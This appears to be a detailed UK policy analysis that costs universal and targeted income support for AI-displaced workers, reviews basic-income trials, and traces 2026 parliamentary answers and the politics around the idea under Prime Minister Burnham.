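A basic income funded by income tax would also lose revenue when people lost their jobs. Under the £100 scheme, the worker on £39,000 would pay £11,310 a year in income tax, compared with £5,286 now. If she lost her job, the Treasury would lose all of that, but it would not have to start paying her a basic allowance because she would already be receiving £100 a week. Under the present system, it would lose £5,286 and, if she qualified, start paying her about £5,100 in Universal Credit. Her job loss would therefore cost the public finances a similar amount under either system if she qualified for Universal Credit, but about twice as much with a basic income if she did not. If three million such workers lost their jobs and found no others, the scheme would lose £34 billion of its funding, which people still working would have to make up.

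### Paying only the people AI displaces

A payment limited to displaced workers would cost far less than a universal one, unless AI displaced an enormous number of people. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* estimated that AI might raise unemployment by up to 180,000 by 2030. The British Safety Council's *AI could displace 3m UK jobs but losses to be offset* reported that AI might displace up to 275,000 private-sector workers a year at the peak. The IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* estimated that the generative AI that existed in 2024 could eliminate 1.5 million jobs in the worst case.

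The sums below assume that each person receives the payment for a full year. The last column shows £300 a week because a smaller group would allow a higher rate.

| People receiving it | Cost at £100 a week | Cost at £300 a week |
|---|---:|---:|
| 180,000 | £0.9bn | £2.8bn |
| 275,000 | £1.4bn | £4.3bn |
| 1.5 million | £7.8bn | £23.4bn |
| 7 million | £36.4bn | £109.2bn |

The Digital Services Tax alone would just about pay for the smallest of these. The illustrative £5 billion levy would cover £300 a week for 275,000 people, so Stockwood's idea of charging technology companies is fairly realistic for a targeted payment but not for a universal one. Paying £300 a week to seven million displaced workers would cost almost as much as paying £100 a week to every adult.

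These figures don't subtract the Universal Credit that some recipients would otherwise have claimed, so the true cost would be lower. They also assume that officials can tell which redundancies AI caused. If they couldn't, and two other redundant workers qualified for every one displaced by AI, the cost would rise from £4.3 billion to £12.9 billion. That is still about a ninth of the net cost of the universal scheme, so a government could afford to be generous in deciding who qualified. The graduates whom firms had never hired would be harder to include, because they would not have been made redundant.

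## What trials show and whether a universal payment suits sudden job loss

A basic income could fail redundant workers by discouraging them from looking for another job, or by paying too little to support them until they found one. Researchers have tested the first possibility in several countries, and in the best trials, unconditional payments reduced employment slightly or not at all. Whether the payment would be too small can mostly be calculated from benefit rules, which determine what a particular person would receive.

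All the trials paid a chosen group for a limited time, so strictly they tested guaranteed income and not UBI.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Comparison group | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 similar people on $50 a month | Employment 4.1 percentage points lower; 1 to 2 fewer hours a week |
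| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | Other people on the same benefits | 1.5 more days of work in the first year, which could be chance |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 similar people | No change in employment; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Wales, 2022–25 | 644 young people leaving care | £1,600 a month before tax for two years | Care leavers in Wales and England who missed the scheme | Results due in 2027 |
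| Ireland, 2022–26 | 2,000 arts workers | €325 a week for three and a half years | About 1,000 arts workers | 11 more hours a week on creative work |

### Whether people worked less

The OpenResearch trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund, is the most informative. It raised recipients' household income by about 40 per cent, and 96 per cent of participants were still answering the main survey near the end. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) combines surveys with employers' records and estimates that employment fell by 4.1 percentage points. Surveys alone gave a fall of 2.3 points, and employers' records alone gave 6.6. The records miss some freelance and gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into it, so they prefer the combined figure.

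Recipients' spells out of work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about pay and conditions and found no improvement, although supporters of a basic income often hope that people who can afford to search for longer will find better jobs. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure.

In the German trial, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found the same employment rate among recipients as in the control group, and their 2026 version reaches the same conclusion. With only 107 recipients, the margin of error ran from 5 points lower to 5 points higher, so the finding is compatible with the American result. The two trials also agree closely on working hours. None of the German participants was unemployed at the start, so the trial is better evidence on whether people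 leave jobs than on how unemployed people look for them.

Finland's trial replaced an unemployment benefit with a payment of about the same value, €560 a month, so people without work were no richer. But they could keep the payment if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculated that taking a job at €2,000 a month would leave a typical recipient about €1,150 better off, compared with €690 under the ordinary rules.

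That large increase in the reward for working added 1.5 days of employment in the first year, compared with the control group's average of 49 days. The second-year gain was 6.6 days, but a benefit reform in January 2018 had changed the rules differently for the two groups. VATT's *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated*, a commentary from the Finnish institute that employed two of the researchers, gives a range of 1.5 to 6 days for the effect.

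Removing the duty to look for work did no visible harm in Finland's trial, and letting people keep the payment when they found a job helped little. Many recipients had been out of work for a long time, and a third had only a basic education, so they may have lacked the skills employers wanted. The trial also left out people on earnings-related unemployment insurance, the group most like professionals who have just lost good jobs.

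In Ireland the money mainly changed what kind of work people did. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts* found that after two years, recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group. Hot Press' *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme* reported that they had cut their work in other sectors by three hours. This gives some support to Niemietz's prediction that a basic income would produce more art, but the scheme chose people who were already artists, so it can't show whether people who lose other kinds of jobs would become artists.

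RTÉ, Ireland's national broadcaster, reported that recipients there were also 38 percentage points less likely to receive jobseekers' payments. An income of €325 a week reduces the need for a jobseeker's payment whether or not the recipient finds a job, so this difference doesn't show that the scheme got people into work. In February 2026, an MP asked the Treasury whether it had assessed a similar scheme for Britain. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Arts* (2026), cites Arts Council England's funding and mentions no assessment.

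The trials only weakly support the retraining part of Stockwood's suggestion. The share of German recipients in training or education rose by about 3 percentage points. The OpenResearch payments had no significant effect on whether people gained degrees, although the estimates were larger for younger participants.

### What happened when the Welsh payments stopped

The Welsh pilot is the closest thing Britain has to a large trial. It offered the payment to everyone leaving care who turned 18 in a twelve-month period, and 97 per cent of them accepted. Since nobody was left for a randomised control group, the researchers will compare recipients with care leavers in England and with those in Wales who turned 18 too late to qualify, as they explained in The MJ, a local government magazine. If jobs for young people recovered faster in one country than the other, the researchers could mistake that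 difference for an effect of the payment.

The evaluators have so far published interviews, which can show why people acted as they did but not how common each reaction was. In Welsh Government's *Basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation* (2026), some recipients said the money let them pay for courses or wait for suitable work. Others said they felt less urgency to find a job, and one head of service described young people who had been working and then stopped. Many said stable jobs were hard to find in any case.

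Recipients' accounts of how the pilot ended are more relevant to a soft landing. They had taken home £1,280 a month for two years, and one compared losing the payment to somebody taking away a blanket. When the payments ended, some moved to Universal Credit and struggled with both the lower income and the benefit's conditions. Savings ran out quickly, and some people fell into debt.

A lifelong UBI would avoid that drop, but a temporary payment for displaced workers might only postpone it. A government could taper the payment over several months instead of stopping it on a fixed date, although people still out of work at the end would need other support.

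### Why the American pilots support opposite claims

Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. They work at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank in Washington. The pilots paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 of the pilots both assigned payments at random and published results on employment.

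Those 30 results range from a fall of 18.9 percentage points to a rise of 20, and the average depends on the weight given to each pilot.

| Method | Effect on employment |
|---|---:|
| Count every pilot equally | +0.8 points |
| Take the median pilot | −0.5 points |
| Count every recipient equally | −0.4 points |
| Average the four largest pilots | −3.2 points |

Corinth and Mayhew give the first, second and fourth figures. The third comes from weighting each pilot's result in their appendix by its number of recipients. In the simple average, a Denver pilot with 402 recipients and a 20-point rise counts as much as a Los Angeles pilot with 3,202 recipients and a 4-point fall.

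Small pilots are unreliable because chance can outweigh the effect they are meant to measure. The median pilot had 151 recipients. If about half of them would have had jobs anyway, and the control group was of similar size, chance alone could easily move the measured difference in employment by 10 percentage points in either direction, so a true fall of 3 points would be very hard to detect.

But a large pilot can still be unreliable. The Los Angeles pilot, the largest of all, lost 55 per cent of its original sample, and its result could be badly wrong if the people who stopped answering were mostly those who had found work, or mostly those who hadn't. The other three large pilots still average a fall of about 3 points, but two had falls of 4 to 5 points and one had a result close to zero.

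In its review, University of Chicago Urban Labs instead looked for randomised studies with a published analysis plan, a large enough sample and similar drop-out rates among recipients and controls. Its selection includes Baby's First Years, a study of mothers that found a fall of only 1 point. That study had 400 recipients, below the AEI's cut-off of 500.

Campaigners on each side choose the summary that suits them. The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*, an attack on UBI as a response to AI, relies on the four largest pilots, which it calls more credible. Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded pilots, concludes from more than 40 pilots in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment. Its evidence includes studies without random assignment and recipients' own accounts.

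The OpenResearch trial shows how results without a control group can mislead. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that employment among recipients rose from 58 to 72 per cent. Employment in the control group also rose, from 59 to 74 per cent, because the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Without that comparison, readers might have credited the payments with the 14-point rise among recipients.

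The OpenResearch result deserves the most weight because it combines a large sample with official records and very few drop-outs. A fall of about 4 points is significant, but far smaller than the mass withdrawal from work that some critics predict. The payment that produced this fall also made people much better off, which a British UBI would not do for most workers.

### What no trial has tested

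No trial has paid everybody in a country for life, raised the money by taxing them, and done so while employers needed fewer workers. Each of those conditions could change the result.

Paying everybody could affect wages, rents and attitudes to work. The German trial paid 107 people in a country of over 80 million, so no employer had a reason to change what it offered. Bernhard and colleagues accept that the effects of a larger scheme are harder to predict.

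Taxation matters even more, because trial recipients get the money without paying higher taxes to fund it. Donors funded the German payments. Under the £100-a-week scheme costed earlier, a British worker on £39,000 would end up £824 a year worse off and keep less of each extra pound she earned. She would have no extra income to let her work fewer hours, but she would have less reason to work overtime. The trials measured how people respond to extra income and provide almost no evidence of how they would respond to that tax rise.

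The trials' limited duration could bias the results either way. Few people would abandon a career for three years of payments, so a lifelong income might reduce work more. But people may also take time off because they know the money will end. In the OpenResearch trial, the gap in employment grew during the second and third years, then seemed to narrow near the end as recipients looked harder for jobs.

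Alaska's annual dividend is universal and permanent. Jones and Marinescu, whom Bernhard and colleagues cite, found that it had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, and it comes from oil revenue, so it doesn't require higher taxes.

If demand for labour falls, any loss of motivation might matter less. If 50 paralegals apply for each vacancy and one of them stops looking, someone else fills the job and the economy loses nothing. But a person who stops looking for several years may find it harder to return when jobs reappear. Most of the American pilots ran while employment was recovering, which is nearly the opposite of what Stockwood feared. Corinth and Mayhew doubt that the results would carry over to a labour market that AI had already transformed.

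None of these trials recruited people because they had just lost a job. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) claims that cash has its largest and most consistent effects during transitions, such as the arrival of a child or a serious illness. If that is also true of redundancy, it is a good reason to help people when they lose a job, but a targeted payment would also do that.

### A finance worker who loses her job

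Suppose a London bank automates the work of a 36-year-old operations manager on £60,000 and makes her redundant. She takes home about £3,780 a month, ignoring pension contributions. She has worked there for six full years, lives alone in a rented flat, spends £2,500 a month and has £20,000 in savings. The amounts below use 2026-27 rates.

Her employer must pay her a week's wages for each full year she has worked there since the age of 22. She earns £1,154 a week, but the law caps the weekly amount used in this calculation at £751, so the minimum is £4,506. That would cover less than two months of her spending. Many banks pay more. She is also entitled to six weeks' notice.

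She has paid enough National Insurance to claim Jobseeker's Allowance (JSA), which pays a flat rate of £95.55 a week, or about £414 a month, for up to six months. Her savings don't affect it.

Universal Credit treats her redundancy pay as savings, so she starts with about £24,500, above the £16,000 limit, and gets nothing. If she lives on JSA and her savings, her savings fall to the limit after about four months. Her award could then include the £425 basic allowance and, say, £950 for rent, minus her JSA and a deduction for any savings above £6,000. By the seventh month, when her JSA has ended, she would receive about £1,280. After a year she would get the full £1,375, but by then she would have spent nearly four-fifths of her initial savings.

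Britain has no earnings-related unemployment insurance, but a scheme that paid 60 per cent of former salary for a year would give her £3,000 a month, or about £2,610 after income tax. That would cover her spending without drawing on her savings. If she still had no job when the insurance ended, those savings would again disqualify her from Universal Credit.

A UBI of £100 a week would give her £433 a month, the same amount it paid her while she was working. With JSA, she would have £847 a month, or 22 per cent of her old take-home pay. In the four months before she could claim Universal Credit, the UBI would be worth about £1,700 to her. After that it would mostly replace her basic allowance. As insurance against a short spell of unemployment, the scheme would be a poor deal for her, because for each full year she worked on £60,000 it would have cost her about £2,700 more in tax than it paid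 her.

A UBI would be more useful to her if she lived with a partner who earned £50,000. The partner's wages would rule out Universal Credit however little the couple had saved, so she would have no benefit income once her JSA ended. Under a UBI she would still have £433 a month of her own.

### A graduate who has never had a job

Another example is a 22-year-old graduate who hoped to join the same bank, which has stopped recruiting trainees. He lives with his parents, has £1,000 in savings and has never had a paid job.

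He gets no redundancy pay, because he has not been made redundant, and no JSA, because he has no National Insurance record. An earnings-related scheme would not help him either, because he has no earnings to insure. At the time of the basic income trial, Finland's earnings-related scheme covered only people who had joined an unemployment fund and worked for at least six of the previous 28 months.

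Universal Credit ignores his parents' income and pays him £339 a month, the lower rate for single people under 25, as long as he looks for work. A UBI of £433 a month would replace that allowance, leaving him £94 a month better off and free to take a full-time course. If he moved in with a partner on a good salary, he would lose his Universal Credit but keep a UBI.

| Support | Finance worker, month 1 | Finance worker, month 7 | Finance worker, month 13 | Graduate, each month |
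|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Statutory redundancy pay | £4,506 once | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Jobseeker's Allowance | £414 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Universal Credit | £0 | About £1,280 | £1,375 | £339 |
| Earnings-related insurance (hypothetical) | £3,000 | £3,000 | £0 | £0 |
| UBI of £100 a week (hypothetical) | £433 | £433 | £433 | £433 |

Adding the rows together doesn't give a combined income, because some payments would reduce or replace others. The Universal Credit row assumes that neither hypothetical scheme exists, and the insurance figures are before tax.

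### Who gets a soft landing

If a soft landing means a gradual fall in income, insurance provides one but a modest UBI doesn't. The finance worker's problem is that her income suddenly no longer covers her bills. To match the insurance payment, a UBI would have to pay every adult £3,000 a month, at a gross cost of nearly £2 trillion a year.

Insurance wouldn't help the graduate, who may be more typical of the people AI has affected so far, since the British evidence points to reduced hiring more than to redundancies. If AI displaces workers as fast as Stockwood described, more people will be in the finance worker's position. A government that expected both reduced hiring and redundancies would need earnings-related help for people who lose jobs and a reliable minimum for people who haven't yet found one.

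Some of this wouldn't require a new benefit. Ministers could ignore savings for the first year after a redundancy. The finance worker could then claim Universal Credit straight away, which would bring her income to £1,375 a month after the usual wait of about five weeks for the first payment. She would get over £500 a month more than from JSA and the £100-a-week UBI together, and the state would pay the extra support only to people who had lost their jobs. This change would still leave out people with well-paid partners, unless ministers also relaxed the rule on partners' income.

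Officials running a special payment for workers displaced by AI would have to decide who qualified, and Ireland's new arts scheme shows how slow that can be. The scheme will pay another 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years. More than 10,000 people applied before the deadline in May 2026, but officials had selected only 1,247 by late November, according to *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026). Officials can't fill the remaining places until they have decided all the appeals, so some artists will receive nothing until 2027, according to *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026). Artists may be unusually hard to define, but so is a redundancy caused by AI, and the finance worker would have to pay rent within a month.

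People still out of work after a year may need something other than cash. In Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian town, a pilot guaranteed a job to everyone unemployed for more than nine months. Nearly everyone offered a job accepted. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who evaluated the pilot, report in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) that participants gained routine and social contact as well as income, at a net public cost of about €220 per person per month. They found no sign that the scheme displaced other jobs, though a pilot in one town can't show what a national scheme would do.

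Kasy also worked on the German trial, where recipients reported better mental health and a stronger sense of purpose. He and Lehner therefore see cash and guaranteed jobs as complements. They think cash suits most people, while a job suits those whom long unemployment has cut off from working life. The graduate could join that second group if trainee posts don't return, and a first job might then help him more than an extra £94 a month.

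## How far the idea went inside government

There is no public sign that the government did formal work on a UBI. A serious proposal would normally leave some trace, such as a costing, a consultation or a team of officials. But ministers don't disclose Cabinet discussions, and government papers usually stay closed for 20 years, so outsiders could easily miss early talks. The best evidence is what ministers told Parliament when asked how they would support people who lost their jobs to AI.

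### The department that pays benefits

On 2 July 2025, about seven months before Stockwood's interview, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is responsible for benefits, told an MP that UBI was "not being considered as an alternative social security system" by the department. The minister, Alison McGovern, who has since left that post, was answering a question about what trials in Britain implied for the department's policies, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

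She gave the same written answer that day to a question about trials abroad and their effects on employment and poverty. Two weeks later an MP asked what lessons she had learned from those trials, and she referred the MP back to her earlier reply (Parallel Parliament, *Employment and Poverty*, 2025). She never said whether anyone in the department had read the results.

McGovern's answer doesn't rule out Stockwood's claim. She spoke only for the DWP, while he worked in the Treasury and the business department. She also ruled out a replacement for the benefits system, and a temporary payment for workers displaced by AI would not be one. Her answer is good evidence that the DWP had no plan for a UBI in mid-2025, but it can't show what people in other departments were saying by the following January.

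The Conservative MP Andrew Snowden asked whether the DWP had modelled how AI might affect the number of people claiming Universal Credit up to 2029-30. Sir Stephen Timms, a DWP minister, said in a written answer in October 2026 that "no such specific modelling exercise has been undertaken".

Officials could have costed a UBI without this model, because the cost hardly depends on how many people AI displaces. They would need the model for a targeted payment, which fits Stockwood's words slightly better, because they would have to estimate how many people would claim and how many of them would have received Universal Credit anyway. The Treasury or the AI Economics Institute may have made its own estimate, but nine months after the interview, the department that would probably run such a payment had not done the basic calculations.

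### Answers about displaced workers

The interview gave Parliament a reason to ask about income support, and ministers had several chances to mention it.

| Date in 2026 | What the question was about | What the minister offered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Plans to support workers affected by technological change | The Future of Work Unit and AI training |
| 19 March | Income support or retraining for displaced staff | Monitoring, preparation for "possible futures" and AI training |
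| 13 April | AI's effect on employment | Monitoring, AI training, apprenticeships and the youth guarantee |
| 5 June | AI's effect on employment and on moves between jobs | The AI Economics Institute and AI training |
| 8 September | Steps to reduce the risk of displacement | The institute, AI training, apprenticeships and job placements |
| 16 November | Cabinet discussions about entry-level jobs | Much the same, plus an AI taskforce and apprenticeships at data centres |

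A peer tabled the February question on 29 January, the day British outlets were reporting Stockwood's remarks. Baroness Lloyd replied two weeks later that the government was planning for "a range of plausible outcomes". She promised workers "practical help and support", but the help she described was advice from the new unit and training in AI skills.

The March question came closest to Stockwood's "concessionary arrangement". It was about what consideration the government had given to "transitional income support or retraining mechanisms", and how those measures would affect productivity and the public finances. According to Hansard, Lloyd replied that the unit would give "timely advice on when new policies should be implemented". She added that the government was "preparing for a range of possible futures", then turned to its plan to train 10 million workers.

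Her reply covered retraining but not income support, which was easy to do because the question had asked about one "or" the other. She didn't say whether anybody had considered such a payment, what it might cost, or how many jobs would have to be lost before the government introduced one. Preparations for one of those possible futures could include a basic income, but they could also include almost any other policy.

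In November Catherine Fookes, the Labour MP for Monmouthshire, asked what the work and pensions secretary had discussed with Cabinet colleagues about AI and entry-level jobs. Andrew Western, answering for the DWP, listed policies but did not say whether any discussion had taken place. He wrote in the answer, published in Hansard, that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". If ministers believe that, they have little reason to announce income support now, even if they have discussed it privately.

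None of these questions used the words "universal basic income", so no minister had to accept or reject it, and ministers' silence on it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Treasury's reply about a basic income for artists, in Parallel Parliament, didn't accept or reject the idea either. No UK government statement since the interview seems to have named UBI as an option.

It is more likely that a few ministers, advisers or officials had talked about the idea informally than that the government had been "actively discussing the introduction of the benefit", as O'Donnell wrote. Ten months of answers about displaced workers contain no hint of any new payment, which would be surprising if the government had been actively discussing one, but is to be expected if the talk was only informal. Informal talk is also closer to what Stockwood said.

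### The July hearing and the missing report

MPs on the Business and Trade Committee could have pressed ministers harder than a written question allows. Their inquiry into AI and the workforce took oral evidence in April, June and July 2026. One of the last witnesses was Carl-Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the Oxford estimate of vulnerable jobs that Stockwood had doubted in 2018.

On 8 July, 12 days before the change of prime minister, the Business and Trade Committee questioned three ministers. Chris Bloore, a Labour MP, asked the employment rights minister, Kate Dearden, what work her department had done on the jobs Britain could lose if retraining went wrong. She talked about secure work and called the evidence on AI and employment "quite inconclusive" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). She did not describe any plan for such job losses.

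Kanishka Narayan gave a more worried answer. He said that the AI industry had once taken about 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue and now took less than two. He added that models could do a growing share of the tasks in well-paid office jobs, but he saw "no signs of net job loss" in the British figures.

At the end, the chair, Liam Byrne, gave each minister a minute to advise the next prime minister. Blair McDougall wanted more businesses to adopt technology, Dearden wanted workers to have a say in it, and Narayan wanted Britain to make chips. None of them suggested an income for people who lost their jobs. Benefits were outside all three ministers' briefs, so the omission is only modest evidence about the government as a whole. But Narayan was the minister for AI in the department that housed the Future of Work Unit, so he would probably have heard of any such proposal under consideration.

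The inquiry has apparently not led to a report on jobs. The Business and Trade Committee's web page for it listed none in early November, four months after the final hearing. By then the committee had been renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match a reorganised department. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long new inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance, which began in October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

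That inquiry's first report came out on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI, such as the lack of legal power to test models before release or to stop a company from deploying one. None of these gaps involves jobs or incomes. The committee plans further reports, so it may come back to the workforce. The dividend fund Byrne proposed in August remains his own idea, not the committee's.

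### A new prime minister

Burnham took office on 20 July (The Citizen, *Burnham becomes prime minister, vowing 10-year plan for Britain*, 2026), and Stockwood left the government the next day. Nothing published connects his departure with UBI. About 82 ministers had taken up new roles by the end of the week, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*, and several of Starmer's closest allies had left government. Stockwood had publicly backed Starmer to lead Labour into the next election, and his exit needs no special explanation in a reshuffle of that size.

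Burnham also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, along with the post of technology secretary, which Kendall had held. The largest part of the department's work appears to have gone to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the rest to the culture department and a new office serving the prime minister and Cabinet.

Narayan gained from the change, becoming AI minister in both the business department and the Cabinet Office, with the right to attend cabinet. He acknowledged the risks, writing that "it is right that the British public shares those worries, for jobs", as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported. Burnham separately made Lord Vallance, a former science minister, chair of an AI taskforce.

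A seat at cabinet lets Narayan raise job losses with the people who control taxes and benefits, but he controls neither. Burnham kept Pat McFadden as work and pensions secretary so that he could continue his welfare reforms, and six of the department's seven ministers stayed. The reshuffle therefore changed who ran AI policy much more than who ran benefits, and any basic income would need the benefits ministers.

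### Burnham's interest in basic income

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, looked more promising for campaigners than his predecessor. Two days after he took office, Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* (2026) reported that he had "previously supported the idea". The Common Sense Policy Group's researchers had proposed their Greater Manchester pilot while he was mayor there, but this is better evidence of their hopes for him than of his own commitment.

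Supporting a UBI as a mayor is also fairly easy, because a mayor can't set income tax or abolish the tax-free allowance. As prime minister, Burnham could do both if Parliament agreed, but by then he had promised not to do most of what a UBI would require.

In the spring, while campaigning to return to Parliament, Burnham said he would not raise the rates of income tax, VAT or employees' National Insurance. *What would Andy Burnham do if he becomes Prime Minister?* (Green, 2026) also reported that he had hinted at raising the tax-free allowance. The £100-a-week scheme costed earlier depends on abolishing that allowance for most taxpayers and raising income tax rates, so he can't introduce anything like it without breaking his promise on tax.

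When discussing how to replace council tax, Burnham said he had "long been persuaded of the argument for a land value tax". The Adam Smith Institute suggests such a tax could pay for a small basic income, but if it only replaced the money that councils already raise, nothing would be left for a universal payment.

He also questioned Labour's increase in employers' National Insurance. Reversing it would make workers cheaper to employ and might keep a few from losing their jobs to software, but the Treasury would have less money to support those who do.

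According to the Institute for Government, Burnham intends to govern on Labour's existing manifesto and does not plan an early election. Labour promised to explore a UBI pilot in its 2019 manifesto, under Jeremy Corbyn, but not in the 2024 manifesto on which it won. A government can add policies between elections, but Burnham could comfortably add a pilot at most under his present promises, not a scheme that costs £111 billion a year.

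Other parties would not put much pressure on him to go further. The Green Party of England and Wales has long supported UBI. Liberal Democrat members voted for it at their 2020 conference, but in 2023 the party chose a "guaranteed basic income" instead, a minimum for people on low incomes, delivered through the existing benefits system. The Conservatives rejected UBI while in office. Public anxiety about AI might change the politics, but the King's College London poll that Byrne cited measured fear of the problem. People worried about losing their jobs might prefer a UBI, better insurance or tighter limits on AI.

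### What Burnham has said in office

At Labour's conference on 29 September, Burnham promised "a new social contract for the 21st century", as ABC News reported in *Andy Burnham pledges a big shakeup for Britain* (2026). Almeida and Ponce Bertello had used nearly the same phrase for UBI the year before, so a hopeful campaigner could read it as a reference to the idea. But the phrase doesn't commit him to any particular policy, and politicians have used it for many different ones. According to *Andy Burnham addresses party conference for the first time as Prime Minister* (2026), he began his case for change with the cost of living and a Westminster that had failed to treat all parts of the country fairly.

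The autumn Budget was a more reliable guide to his government's priorities. In it, the government ruled out broad-based tax rises and gave the AI Economics Institute extra money for research, not for supporting displaced workers.

By the end of November, Burnham was talking about AI with much more urgency, but about a different danger. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). When Byrne asked him about AI-enabled attacks and companies using AI to improve AI, Burnham read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which warned that using AI to improve AI was speeding up development. Burnham wanted people to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI" (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*,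 2026).

If AI helps to build better AI, employers may be able to automate more work sooner, and the government would have less time to prepare a payment. In September, after leaving the government, Darren Jones had already warned of the strain on the public finances, International Business Times UK reported.

### The welfare reform the government did back

On 17 November the government backed the core principles of former health secretary Alan Milburn's review of youth employment. The review covers the roughly 1 million people aged 16 to 24 who are not in work, education or training. EconoTimes' *UK Backs Core Milburn Reforms, Sets Out Welfare Plans in Stages* (2026) reported that some young Universal Credit claimants would get a guaranteed job sooner from April, and that a White Paper with the full plans would follow in 2027.

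Milburn's review includes a means-tested income floor. Young people would receive a Youth Allowance and accept obligations in return. BIEN's definition of a basic income excludes both means tests and obligations, so the most substantial welfare reform of Burnham's first months keeps the two features that campaigners most want to remove.

In *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, an article for BIEN, Lee (2026) argues that the review would preserve the perverse incentives it is meant to remove, because its payments would still shrink as a young person's circumstances improved. Lee also asks how much of the promised investment would go on administration, and whether "employment, education and training" covers everything young people contribute to society.

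Lee is right about how the payment affects incentives, but taxes affect them too. If the 22-year-old graduate who can't find a trainee post took part-time work now, he would lose 55p of Universal Credit for each pound he earned. Under the £100-a-week scheme he would keep the whole payment but pay 29p in tax on each pound from the first, because he would no longer have a tax-free allowance. Milburn proposes a work allowance, which would let him earn a certain amount before his benefit fell. If he worked only a few hours a week, he could keep more of his earnings under Milburn's plan than under the UBI. Once he earned more than the allowance, the UBI would probably be better for him, depending on how quickly his benefit shrank.

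The review would not help the 36-year-old operations manager whose bank has automated her work, because she is too old for a Youth Allowance. So far the government has offered workers like her training and the existing benefits, although the sudden loss of established jobs was what led Stockwood to mention a basic income.
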